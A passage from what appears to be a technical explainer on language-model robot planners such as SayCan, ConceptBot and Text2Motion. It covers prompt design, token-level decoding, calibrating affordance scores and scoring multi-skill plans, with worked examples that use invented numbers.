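Most of the benefit comes from the first few examples. With no examples, the model planned about half the requests, including "Can I have a redbull please?", but seldom chose "done". One example largely taught it the format. Each request counts for two percentage points, so the dip between four and eight examples is one or two requests and is probably noise. All these rates are likely to be higher than a real robot would achieve, because the simulator's affordance scores are designed to match the right answer.

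Ahn and colleagues also got better plans when they numbered the steps and put each on its own line than when they joined them with "and then". PaLM did better with examples written as a conversation, where the person asks "How would you…" and the robot answers "I would…". Requests phrased as plain commands still worked with that prompt.

The choice of examples can bias the scores. If every example involves apples, for instance, the scores for apple skills will be distorted. Holtzman and colleagues describe earlier research that found related biases. When a prompt contains examples, models favour answers that occur often in the examples, answers that come late in the prompt, and common words. The examples in SayCan's published prompt cover 18 items, only three of which (the sponge, the water bottle and the coke) are among the 15 objects in the test kitchen. This keeps the bias towards any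 one test object small, but those three may still have a slight advantage over others, such as the Pepsi or the energy bar.

A prompt that works well with one model may work less well with another. SayCan's planning success rate in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 70% when FLAN replaced PaLM, and its rate on long requests fell from 73% to 47%.

### Negation and vague requests

Better names and examples don't help much if the language model misreads the request. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. They report that, besides stopping too early, the model struggles with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", and with indirect descriptions, such as a request for a drink with caffeine. SayCan planned correctly for 67% of the 15 instructions that replaced an object or place with a more general term, and for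 all 15 that replaced the verb.

Ahn and colleagues say that language models in general have trouble with negation. This is probably because mentioning an apple makes the word "apple" more probable in the reply, even after "isn't". The affordance score can't correct this, because the apple is easy to pick up. Dividing by the prior could make the problem worse, since the request raises the apple's probability above its usual level.

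In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. Here it writes a sentence explaining what the user wants, and the software adds that sentence to the prompt and scores the skills as before. When a user asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the skills that mention lime soda then scored highest. The explanation turns an indirect request into one that names the object, which label scoring handles well. If the explanation names the wrong object, the skills that mention that object will presumably score highest.

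The evidence for this is thin. Ahn and colleagues present three plans as a few successful examples and give no success rate. The new prompt also contains an example with "something that isn't a fruit", so the model had already seen a negation solved. Unlike the standard prompt, it also lists all the objects and places in the kitchen, which could account for some of the improvement.

Huang and colleagues later tested a version of this idea on the kitchen robot. While the model writes its explanation, an object detector influences the words that name objects, so that the explanation mentions things the camera can see. SayCan's usual scoring then produces the plan. On requests that didn't name the object, such as "bring me the fruit", planning success rose from 33% with plain SayCan to 58%, and execution success rose from 25% to 44%. On requests that did name it, both systems planned correctly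 85% of the time. This is better evidence for the idea, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the explanation and the detector, and all the necessary objects were in view.

Newer language models handle some of these requests without help. *ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) re-ran SayCan with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tried each request ten times. SayCan succeeded in 100% of trials when the request named the objects and 84% when it used general terms. Half the failures came from a single request, for chips and "something to wipe a spill", because SayCan usually brought the chips but not the sponge.

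Success fell to 31% on requests that only imply what the user wants, such as "I got the plate dirty!", partly because the evaluators accepted only the safest and most stable plan. SayCan put the sponge on the dirty plate, but the evaluators wanted the sponge brought to the user.

Leanza and colleagues' system, ConceptBot, reached 87% on the implied requests. Before planning, it has a language model restate the request as explicit commands, using facts about the objects from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense relations. Without those facts it reached 64%, still twice SayCan's rate. So restating the request probably helps a lot on its own, although the two systems also differ in how they score skills.

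### Scoring names, choosing tokens or counting answers

The model has to process every skill name at every step, so the computation grows with the list. It is manageable for a few dozen skills but becomes large when a command combines an object with a destination, since 20 objects and 20 destinations make 400 commands.

Grounded Decoding does not need a list of skills because it builds a command one token at a time. For each possible next token, it multiplies the language model's probability by a feasibility score for the command with that token added, then keeps the token with the highest product. The feasibility score therefore has to work on incomplete commands. Huang and colleagues explain that "pick up" should score high if the robot can pick up anything, and that the score should depend on a particular object only once the command names one.

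*Greedy* decoding, which always keeps the single best token, can get stuck with a bad start. This happens in the spilled-coke example if the five labels are the only things the model might write. The two commands beginning with "pick" have language scores of 0.45 and 0.15, so "pick" has a probability of 0.60. The coke can is within reach, so "pick" gets a feasibility score of 0.80 and a product of 0.48. "Find" gets 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, so greedy decoding chooses "pick". Because the sponge is out of reach, it then ends up with "pick up the coke can", whereas scoring whole names would have chosen "find a sponge".

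*Beam search* reduces this risk by carrying several partial commands forward and comparing them when they are complete. With room for two, it would have kept "find" alongside "pick" and finished with the right command. Huang and colleagues compared both methods with SayCan:

| Method | Success rate | Tokens, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding, greedy | 50% | 1 |
| Grounded Decoding, beam search | 60% | 4.3 |
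| SayCan, scoring every name | 64% | 113.7 |

Beam search recovers most of the lost accuracy with about a twenty-sixth of the tokens SayCan uses. It also raised the success rate in the hardest simulated maze from 78% to 88%. For a short list, though, SayCan uses few tokens anyway, and scoring every name is still more accurate.

Huang and colleagues' formula for token-level decoding multiplies by the feasibility score once for every token. If a command scores 0.9 at each of five tokens, its language score is multiplied by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so long commands are penalized on feasibility as well as on language. This doesn't matter when greedy decoding compares tokens at the same position, but it can affect a beam search that compares commands of different lengths.

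A designer can also let the model write a step freely and then match it to the most similar skill name. Without affordance scores, Ahn and colleagues got the right plan for 74% of instructions this way, compared with 67% when the model scored the skill names. The difference is only seven instructions out of 101, but it fits the idea that fixed wording lowers some skills' scores. However, a single written answer doesn't provide probabilities to multiply by the affordance scores.

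At each step, ConceptBot's planner asks the model for five written answers, each naming one action. An action's language score is the share of answers that name it, and the planner multiplies this by an affordance score. The length of an action's name no longer directly affects its score, and the method works with any model that returns text. Leanza and colleagues tested ConceptBot with three models and got success rates of 87%, 87% and 80% on the implied requests. Each planning step took about a second and cost about a hundredth of a US cent.

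Five answers give only a coarse score, which moves in steps of 0.2. An action that no answer names gets 0, which rules it out however feasible it is. If the answers were drawn at random according to the language scores in the spilled-coke example, all five would omit "find a sponge" about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

ConceptBot's answers vary even less than random draws would, because the planner sets the model's temperature to 0. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0 it takes the most probable token each time. Leanza and colleagues chose this setting for consistency and use the five answers to smooth out occasional uncertainty. But the five answers will then usually be identical, giving one action a score of 1 and all the others 0, so multiplying by feasibility will rarely change which action is chosen. In the spilled-coke example, all five would be "pick up the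 sponge". Its combined score would be 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 against zero for everything else, and the robot would reach for the missing sponge. ConceptBot lowers this risk by listing the detected objects in the prompt, which gives the model some knowledge of the scene.

### What the model's interface allows

The choice between these methods may depend on which probabilities the designer can get. Scoring a list requires the model's probability for each skill name, including names the model didn't generate. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can compute this for any phrase. Leanza and colleagues note that the ChatGPT interface can optionally return token log-probabilities. If an interface returns them only for text the model has just generated, the designer can't use it to score a skill name the model didn't generate.

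A lettered list avoids part of this problem. The prompt shows every skill with a letter or short code, the model outputs one code, and the probabilities of the codes at that position serve as the language scores. The model produces one token per step instead of processing every name separately, and a long name doesn't directly lower its skill's score. If the interface reports only the few most probable tokens, the remaining skills have no exact score, but each score can be no higher than the lowest one reported. This limit is often enough to rule a skill out. In the spilled-coke example, if the interface reported only the top three language scores, the lowest would be 0.15, so no unreported skill could have a combined score above 0.15, and "find a sponge" would still win with 0.27.

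A designer would still need to shuffle the list and check that the scores stay the same, because language models have a known bias towards answers that come late in a prompt. The codes' probabilities also still sum to 1, so a request for any fruit would split the score among the five fruits as before.

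## Learning and calibrating the feasibility score

The chance of success for "pick up the sponge" depends on where the sponge lies, the light and the quirks of the picking policy, so nobody can work it out just by looking at the kitchen. SayCan therefore learns the affordance score for picking things up from a very large number of attempts, and uses simple rules for its other skills.

### How rewards of 0 and 1 become a chance of success

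Suppose a robot tries to pick up a sponge 100 times from states that its value network can't tell apart, and succeeds 70 times. The network has to give all 100 attempts the same value v. Ahn and colleagues trained theirs with *log loss*, a penalty of −log v for each success and −log(1 − v) for each failure. The total penalty here is

−70 log v − 30 log(1 − v)

which is smallest at v = 0.70. No single attempt earned a reward of 0.70, but the average reward is the value with the lowest penalty.

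Picking up an object takes many time steps, and the reward arrives only at the end. *Temporal-difference learning* moves the value at each step towards the value at the next step, and only the final value towards the actual reward. If half of all approaches lead to a firm grip with a value of 0.9 and half lead to a loose grip with a value of 0.1, the value of the approach settles at 0.5.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that, of all predictors that use what has happened so far, the value function of the running policy has the lowest average squared error against the final outcome. A value function is therefore the right thing to learn for the feasibility score. The value function changes with the policy, even for the same skill.

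SayCan's network takes a camera image, a skill label and a candidate movement, and outputs Q(s, a), the estimated chance of success if the robot starts with movement a in state s. The software tries many movements, narrows the search around the best ones, and uses the highest result as the value of the state:

v(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Ahn and colleagues trained this network for about 100 hours in a simulator. They used 3,000 processors to collect attempts and an image filter to make the simulated kitchen look more like a real one.

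### SayCan's rules for each kind of skill

The raw values are not yet probabilities. Ahn and colleagues write that "artifacts of training" make calibration necessary. Their picking values generally had one level when the skill was impossible and a higher level when it succeeded, so they stretched the range between the two:

affordance score = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), cut off at 0 and 1

A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.50. Ahn and colleagues set the two limits empirically.

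Values can peak well below 1 for several reasons, including discounting, which is easy to overlook. With a discount factor of 0.98 per time step, a skill that is sure to succeed after 35 steps has a value of only 0.49.

| Skills | Affordance score |
|---|---|
| pick up | learned value, stretched from 0.2–0.5 to 0–1 |
| go to, find | a rule based on distance |
| put down | always 1.0 |
| drawer skills | possible whenever the robot is beside the drawer |

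The paper's formula for "go to" and "find" is apparently misprinted as (d_max − d_min) / (d_max − d_min), which equals 1 at every distance. The text bases the score on the distance d to the target, with limits of 0 and 100 metres, so the intended formula is probably (100 − d) / 100. A target 2 metres away would then score 0.98 and one 8 metres away 0.92. Within one kitchen, such a small difference can only affect the choice between skills with nearly equal relevance scores. The formula also doesn't account for whether the path is clear or the object is still at its mapped location.

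The paper describes the score for "put down" in two ways. One sentence bases it on the state of the gripper, while the list of settings fixes it at 1.0, on the grounds that the language model already places putting down after picking up. That ordering doesn't help if the robot drops the object, because the prompt doesn't record the drop. A gripper that has closed completely is holding nothing, so a sensor check could set the score to 0.

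The gap between planning and execution was widest on requests involving the drawer rule, where planning succeeded 100% of the time and execution 33%. The robot hid a 7up in the drawer in 83% of runs, put a Coke away in 17%, and never put away both a Coke and a Pepsi.

Storing one item takes three drawer skills: opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing it. If the three fail independently and equally often, a completion rate of a third means that each succeeds about 69% of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). The rule gives all of them 1.0 once the robot is beside the drawer. This didn't hurt planning, because no competing skill was a better way to open a drawer and the language model put the steps in order. But the scores would have been badly wrong as predictions of whether the coke would end up in the drawer.

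### What distorts the learned value

In the kitchen, the robot picked things up using an imitation policy trained on 68,000 human demonstrations and 12,000 successful attempts by earlier policies. The value function was learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and estimates the success of a different policy. Ahn and colleagues combined the two because the imitation policies succeeded more often, but only reinforcement learning supplied values that reflected the scene.

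This can fail because the two policies may be good at different things. Suppose the simulated policy succeeds 40% of the time at picking up both apples and bags of chips, while the imitation policy succeeds 90% of the time with apples and 50% with chips. Both objects get the same raw value, so applying the same linear rescaling to all objects still gives them equal scores.

Taking the maximum over movements biases the score upward. Suppose the software compares 100 candidate grasps that each have a true 0.10 chance of success, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring grasp gets about 0.10 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. This exceeds SayCan's cutoff of 0.2, even though the grasp's true chance of success is 0.10.

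*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes several ways to limit both problems. Its version of SayCan averages Q over the movements the policy would choose, instead of using the Q-value of the best movement found. It also trains eight Q-functions per skill and uses the lowest of their values when training the policy. Another variant subtracts a multiple of how much the eight values differ from the score, so a skill scores well only if all eight are high.

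The mix of training data can shift the values too. Ahn and colleagues steered the stored attempts for each skill towards 50% successes, which helps a network learn what separates success from failure. But if a network learns from a mix that differs from ordinary use, its outputs shift by a predictable amount. With odds defined as p / (1 − p),

learned odds = true odds × (odds of success in training data / odds of success in ordinary use)

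A skill that ordinarily succeeds 80% of the time has odds of success of 4. Training data split evenly between successes and failures has odds of 1, so the network's odds are four times too small, and a state with a true chance of 0.80 gets a score of 0.50. For a skill that ordinarily succeeds 20% of the time, the network's odds are four times too large, and a state with a true chance of 0.20 also gets 0.50. The selector then can't use these scores to tell the reliable skill from the unreliable one. The error disappears when the image makes the outcome certain, since odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

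It is unclear how much this affected SayCan. The published sampling weight is 1 + 10 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the average success rate of the stored attempts. This weight is lowest when p is 50% and treats successes and failures alike, so it wouldn't produce an even split between them by itself.

Rebalanced data can also make test results look better than they should. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, random pulls and pushes succeeded only about 3% of the time, and the sampling procedure raised the share of successes to at least 40%. The Q-functions then reached over 95% precision (the share of predicted successes that succeeded) and over 95% recall (the share of actual successes that they predicted). If both figures were exactly 95% with 40% successes, the same error rates would give a precision of about 47% with only 3% successes. A planner doesn't choose movements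 at random, so its precision would differ from 47%, but 95% isn't a safe guess either.

Finally, skills succeed less often in new places. When Ahn and colleagues moved from the mock kitchen to the real one, plan success fell only from 84% to 81%, but execution success fell from 74% to 60%. On the 15 requests that spelled out the steps, such as picking up an apple and moving it to the trash, plan success stayed at 93% while execution success fell from 87% to 47%. The right skills still ranked highest but were less likely to succeed, and the paper lists only one pair of rescaling limits for both rooms. Misjudged feasibility also explains most of the failed plans on requests that depended on the state of the robot and the room.

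### A cloth mistaken for a sponge

In the spilled-coke example, the affordance score of 0.10 for "pick up the sponge" corresponds to a raw value of 0.23 under SayCan's rule. Suppose a folded yellow cloth is on the counter, and the network gives a raw value of 0.41.

| Scene | Raw value | Affordance score | Combined score for "pick up the sponge" | Combined score for "find a sponge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
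| bare counter | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.045 | **0.27** |
| cloth on the counter | 0.41 | 0.70 | **0.315** | 0.27 |

The robot now reaches for a sponge that isn't there. The earlier tipping point, an affordance score of 0.60, corresponds to a raw value of 0.38, so an error of 0.15 in the network's output is enough to cause this mistake. Stretching the range from 0.2–0.5 to 0–1 multiplies every error inside it by more than three.

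If the picking policy makes the same mistake as the value function, it will pick up the cloth, which may satisfy the user. Otherwise, the gripper closes on nothing and the plan continues without a sponge.

### A classifier trained on what an expert did

Hazra and colleagues replaced value functions with a text classifier. Their SayCanPay system describes the scene in words, and a small language model called BERT takes the goal, the scene, the steps so far and a candidate action, and outputs a feasibility score. They trained the classifier on several hundred expert plans for each environment. The positive example is the action the expert took next. One negative example comes from another step of the same plan, and another comes from a plan with a different goal.

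Some of these negatives are infeasible. In one of their examples, the robot can't pick up a purple box because the door to its room is still locked. But the training procedure can also use feasible actions as negatives. If the goal is to put three yellow blocks in grey bowls and the expert starts with block 1, moving block 2 first can be a negative even though it would work equally well. An action from another plan may also be possible in the present scene but useless for the goal.

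So the labels record what the expert did next, which depends partly on feasibility and partly on relevance and habit. The classifier can learn relevance because its input includes the goal, which Hazra and colleagues supply so that it can predict whether "done" is appropriate. The planner therefore counts relevance twice when it multiplies this score by the language score.

The training loss doesn't produce probabilities either. It is

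loss = −log [score of the positive action / sum of the scores of all the actions compared]

Halving every score leaves this unchanged, so nothing in the training ties a score of 0.8 to success in 80% of cases.

The classifier usually helped on layouts like those in training. It did no harm in the block-and-bowl task, where Flan-T5 succeeded on 96 of 100 plans with or without it. Hazra and colleagues then tested layouts with new colours, more objects or more rooms. The table shows how many plans out of 100 succeeded when the planner greedily chose one action at a time.

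| Task on unfamiliar layouts | Language model | Language score alone | With feasibility classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks in bowls | Flan-T5 | 94 | 26 |
| blocks in bowls | Vicuna | 30 | 10 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Flan-T5 | 22 | 18 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Vicuna | 30 | 18 |
| grid-world game | Flan-T5 | 1 | 28 |
| grid-world game | Vicuna | 1 | 4 |

A classifier that causes a wrong choice only one time in five would be enough to explain the fall from 94 to 26, because block-and-bowl plans average about six actions and 0.80⁶ is 0.26. Flan-T5 needed little help with feasibility on these tasks, since a robot can usually put any block in any bowl. In the grid-world game, where locked doors and obstacles make many actions impossible, the classifier helped even on new layouts.

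Hazra and colleagues suspect that their trained models don't generalise to unfamiliar data, and the results on familiar layouts support this. The labels may have made generalisation harder, because an expert's next action depends on a block's colour when the goal names one, even though colour hardly affects whether a gripper can lift the block.

A designer can get cleaner labels by trying actions and recording what happens. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* did this in simulation. It generated scenes, ran randomly sampled movements and stored the results of a million attempts per skill. In this data, a feasible action counts as a success even if no expert would have wanted it.

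### Comparing the score with the robot's record

To calibrate the picking score, a designer needs real attempts by the policy the robot will use, in the rooms where the robot will work. The software stores the raw value before each attempt and whether the gripper holds the named object afterwards.

The robot can supply some labels itself. In *CAPEX* (2026), a vision-language model plans several arm positions ahead and gives each one a confidence. The arm's controller then reports whether the arm reached each position or stalled, timed out or hit something. These labels need no human annotation, but they don't show whether the skill succeeded, which a selector needs to know, since an arm can reach its target and close on the wrong object.

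The designer should also have the robot try some skills when their feasibility scores are low. Logs from normal operation include only the skills the robot selected, and it seldom selects skills with low scores, so the logs provide little evidence of which scores are too low.

Here are made-up results for 300 picking attempts, grouped by raw value. The third column applies SayCan's stretching rule to the midpoint of each group, and the fifth gives the 95% confidence interval for the success rate.

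| Raw value | Attempts | Affordance score | Observed success | 95% interval | Refitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 60 | 0.00 | 10% | 5–20% | 0.09 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 60 | 0.17 | 25% | 16–37% | 0.25 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 60 | 0.50 | 45% | 33–57% | 0.46 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 60 | 0.83 | 65% | 52–76% | 0.65 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 60 | 1.00 | 80% | 68–88% | 0.80 |

This is a *reliability table*. Low affordance scores are too low, and high ones are too high. In three of the five groups, the score falls outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the gaps. The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by the number of attempts, is about 12 percentage points.

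*EGT* (2026) reports a table of this kind for a system that predicts whether a robot will complete a path. Across 650 simulated runs, the group with the lowest predictions had an average prediction of 0.07, but 21% of its runs succeeded, with an interval from 13% to 33%. When the system predicted certain success, the robot succeeded 99.2% of the time. Errors at the low end act almost like a veto when the scores are multiplied, even if they seem merely cautious. A skill scored at 0.07 instead of 0.21 needs a language score three times as high as it otherwise would to be chosen.

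### Refitting the score

*Platt scaling* corrects the scores with two fitted numbers, a and b:

log-odds of success = a × (log-odds of the raw value) + b

where the log-odds of p is log[p / (1 − p)]. The designer chooses the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. For the made-up data, a is about 1.9 and b about 1.0, which gives the last column of the table. Changing b also corrects the shift from rebalanced training data, because that shift multiplies all the odds by one factor.

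The refit narrowly changes the choice in the cloth example. A raw value of 0.41 now gives an affordance score of 0.58 instead of 0.70, so "pick up the sponge" has a combined score of 0.26 and the robot chooses "find a sponge", which scores 0.27. The raw value at which the choice changes moves from 0.38 to 0.42. But 0.58 is still far too high for a sponge that doesn't exist, because it is the average success rate over all the scenes that produced a raw value of 0.41, and most of those presumably contained the named object.

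*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. If two neighbouring groups of equal size succeeded 30% and then 24% of the time, it merges them at 27%. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to learned value functions and proves that the calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data. With a few hundred attempts, Platt scaling is usually safer if its curve roughly fits the table.

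Ideally, each skill would have its own fit, but 300 attempts spread over 15 objects leave only 20 per object. Fourteen successes in 20 are consistent with any true rate from 48% to 85%. A reasonable compromise is to fit one slope a for all the picking skills and let b differ between objects. *CAPEX* uses a similar formula with several inputs, so other facts about an attempt can raise or lower the calibrated chance.

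Skills with hand-written scores need the same check. If the designer lowers the picking scores to calibrated values but leaves "put down" and the drawer skills at 1.0, the selector will favour those skills only because their scores were never checked.

### Calibrated scores that don't help

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing skills. In the made-up data, 135 of the 300 attempts succeeded, so a rule that gives every pick a score of 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same score to a sponge in front of the robot and to one in another room.

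The *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, penalises this. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + remaining uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the scores and the observed rates. The remaining uncertainty is the average of r(1 − r), where r is the success rate among attempts with the same score. It is small when the scores separate likely successes from likely failures. If every attempt sits at the middle of its group, the constant 0.45 gets 0 + 0.248 = 0.248, SayCan's stretching rule gets 0.019 + 0.183 = 0.201, and the refitted scores get about 0.183. The stretched scores therefore predict better than the constant, even though they are worse calibrated. Refitting removes most of their calibration error without making them worse at telling scenes apart.

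Refitting can't make a value function better at telling feasible states from infeasible ones. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps a skill's states in the same order, so if a value function rates a state with a cloth above one with a half-hidden sponge, the refitted score will too. Refitting does change how the skill compares with other skills once the software multiplies in the language scores.

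Other tests measure only whether scores are in the right order. *CalVLA* (2026) reports how well a score's ranking separates eventual failures from successes, and warns that this is distinct from calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a rank correlation to check whether tasks with higher uncertainty at the first camera image have lower success rates. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the best task succeeds 95% of the time or 40%, and a selector that multiplies feasibility by relevance needs that rate.

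### Success prediction for newer policies

Much of the recent work concerns *vision-language-action models*, single networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Many of them output a probability for each movement, which looks like a ready-made affordance score. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studies such probabilities and proposes applying Platt scaling separately to each part of the action and averaging the confidence over rewordings of the instruction.

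The probability a policy assigns to a movement measures how typical that movement is of the training demonstrations. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out that if human operators opened and closed an empty gripper at random on the way to an object, a policy that imitates them will be unsure about the gripper, even though its position at that stage doesn't affect the task. In their tests on simulated household tasks, averaging the OpenVLA model's action probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.364 on tasks outside the calibration data, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. A small network that took the same probabilities as input, trained by temporal-difference learning on labelled successes and failures, scored 0.197.

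Calibration only partly carries over to new tasks. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested predictors on 13 pick-and-place tasks with a real robot arm, using 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Their best predictor, which used the policy's internal activations, had a Brier score of 0.150 on tasks it had trained on and 0.215 on new ones. An earlier method with the same inputs scored 0.220 and 0.288, so on new tasks it did worse than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25. The dataset's builders also chose the even split between successes and failures, so a robot that succeeds 80% of the time in daily use would need a new b before its outputs could be treated as probabilities.

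A selector also needs its score before the skill starts, when success is hardest to predict. Most of these predictors receive new observations during the attempt and improve as it goes on. In one failed run in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the predicted chance of success rose when the robot lifted a bowl and fell when the bowl began to tip. Such changes are useful for deciding when to interrupt a skill but come too late for choosing one. A designer who borrows such a predictor should therefore judge it by its output at the first image rather than its average over the whole run.

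### Detecting unfamiliar states

A refitted score is reliable only for states like those in the calibration data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* found that some requests outside the training data, such as picking up a table, got Q-values that were too high, and the planner then selected skills the robot could not perform.

Its remedy uses the eight Q-functions again. They learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so their outputs tend to vary more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. To set the variance threshold for flagging an input, the procedure generates 100,000 impossible requests for each skill and compares the variance of the eight outputs on those requests with the variance on training data. The variance was about ten times larger for the impossible requests. The thresholds were 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing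 and 0.06 for pushing.

For example, if four of the eight networks give "pick up the sponge" 0.8 and the other four give it 0.1, the average of 0.45 hides the disagreement, but the variance of 0.12 is high enough for the software to flag the state. The software can then set the affordance score to 0 or leave the skill out of the comparison.

*VLAConf* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations what a normal attempt looks like and measures how far the current attempt departs from that. It then uses a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert this measurement into a chance of success. The conversion matters because an unfamiliar attempt can still succeed. For example, a robot might be able to pick up a sponge of a new colour without difficulty, but a detector that rejects everything new would stop it from trying.

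The networks can agree and still be wrong, because all eight learned from the same images. If none of those images contained a folded yellow cloth, all eight may give it the same high value. The thresholds also come only from requests that make no sense, so a designer can't assume that they work for poor lighting or a scratched lens. To check, the team can set up lookalikes and awkward scenes on the counter, record the scores and outcomes, and add them to the reliability table. Whenever the team changes the policy, the camera or the room, it has to collect fresh attempts, because the old fit is based on the previous setup.

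## Scoring a sequence of skills instead of the next one

Even a perfectly calibrated affordance score estimates only whether the next skill will succeed. Suppose a user asks for a sponge at the back of a deep counter, beyond the arm's reach. The robot can drag the sponge closer with a spatula, which lies right in front of the gripper, or with a long hook, which hangs in a corner that is hard to reach. The numbers in this example are invented.

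| First skill | Chance that it succeeds | Chance that the pull then succeeds | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the spatula | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| pick up the hook | 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.56** |

If the language model rates the two tools equally, SayCan picks up the spatula, because its feasibility score is 0.90 and the hook's is 0.70. Both scores are correct, but neither includes the pull. A planner that compares pairs of skills picks up the hook, which is twice as likely to bring the sponge within reach.

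SayCan could still recover by putting the spatula down and fetching the hook. But the language model would have to give those skills high scores even though its prompt lists the failed pull as a completed step. The failed pull might also have knocked the sponge behind the stove, where neither tool can reach it.

### Predicting what each skill leaves behind

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that scores whole sequences of skills before the robot moves. The planner aims to maximise the probability that a sequence satisfies the instruction, multiplied by the probability that every skill in it succeeds.

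The robot arm has four skills: pick, place, pull and push. Each takes parameters, such as where to grip an object or how far to pull it, so a plan with the right skills in the right order can still fail. If the robot grips the hook halfway along, the free end may be too short to reach the box. Training rewards the picking policy for lifting the hook regardless of where it grips, so it doesn't favour a grip that suits the pull.

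Every skill has a policy that suggests parameters, a set of Q-functions that estimate the chance of success with those parameters, and a *dynamics model* that predicts where the objects will be afterwards. The software scores the first skill in the current state, predicts the state it will leave, scores the second skill there, and continues to the end of the plan:

P(every skill succeeds) ≈ Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

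Here s₁ is the observed state, s₂ to s_H are predicted states, a₁ to a_H are the parameters, and H is the number of skills. The planner adjusts all the parameters together to raise this product. It samples 10,000 sets of parameters, centres the next round of sampling on the best ten, and repeats this for ten rounds. It can therefore choose a grip that makes the hook slightly harder to lift if that grip makes the pull much easier.

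Adding the Q-values would not work as well as multiplying them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* compares a plan of ten skills that each have a value of 0.9 with a plan of nine skills at 1 and one at 0. The second plan is certain to fail, yet both sums are 9, while the products are 0.35 for the first plan and 0 for the second.

The method for choosing the parameters comes from *STAP* (2022), which compared it with an oracle that tried out plans in the simulator. Using the product of Q-values succeeded almost as often as the oracle and took about a ten-thousandth of the time. However, the comparison used only two relatively simple tasks, and running each skill greedily also worked well on them.

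### Text2Motion's search

Before planning, Text2Motion has a language model translate the instruction into goal conditions, such as the red box being on the rack. Hand-written rules can check whether a predicted state meets these conditions.

1. The language model writes five complete plans. The software optimises the parameters of each and discards plans that never reach the goal or that contain a skill the Q-functions find unfamiliar.
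2. If any plans remain, the planner returns the one with the highest chance of success.
3. If none remain, the language model proposes five possible next skills. The planner multiplies each skill's language score by its Q-value at the predicted state and adds the skill with the highest product to the plan.
4. The planner predicts the state after that skill. If the goal holds there, the plan is complete. Otherwise, the planner returns to step 1 and asks for complete plans from the predicted state.

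SayCan's product of relevance and feasibility scores appears only in step 3. Step 2 chooses among complete plans by feasibility alone, so the language model affects that choice only through the plans it wrote.

The language score also uses more information than SayCan's. After the planner predicts that the robot will pick up the hook, the prompt for the next skill states that the hook is in the gripper. This partly addresses a problem with SayCan, whose language model receives no description of the scene. However, a wrong prediction can make both scores inaccurate.

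Lin and colleagues found that small differences in language score could exclude highly feasible skills, so they damped the language scores with a coefficient of 0.3. If the coefficient multiplies the log-probabilities, as is usual, this is the weighted rule with α = 0.3 and β = 1. An eightfold advantage in language score then shrinks to a factor of about 1.9.

The planner tests for unfamiliar skills by comparing eight Q-functions, as described earlier. This test matters more in a search than in SayCan's loop because the language model can propose skills that make no sense in a predicted state, such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding. One misleadingly high Q-value can rank an impossible plan first, so the planner rejects the whole plan if the test flags any skill in it.

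### What the derivation leaves out

Under the exact chain rule, each skill's score would depend on the success of all earlier skills, and the planner would average over every state those skills might leave. Lin and colleagues approximate this by dropping the earlier successes from the formula, because the planner has already chosen parameters that make success likely. They also replace the average over future states with a single predicted state.

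A single prediction works poorly when a skill can end in very different ways. Suppose half of all pulls leave the sponge in the open, where the robot can grasp it 90% of the time, and half leave it under a shelf, where the robot can grasp it only 10% of the time. The chance of grasping it after a pull is then 50%. Each of Text2Motion's dynamics models predicts only one outcome, and training them to minimise squared error pushes that prediction towards the average of the two positions. The Q-function would then score a grasp at a spot where the sponge never lands.

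Ignoring earlier successes loses information when several skills share a cause of failure. Suppose the camera is misaligned on one day in five, and every skill fails on those days and works on the others. If the Q-functions can't detect the misalignment, each skill gets 0.80, and a five-skill plan gets 0.80⁵ = 0.33. The plan's true chance of success is 0.80, because once the first skill has worked, the others will too.

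### Text2Motion against a SayCan-style selector

Lin and colleagues tested the planners on six simulated tabletop tasks, with ten random layouts each. Some boxes were out of reach until the robot pulled them closer with a hook, and others blocked the path of a box the robot had to push under a rack.

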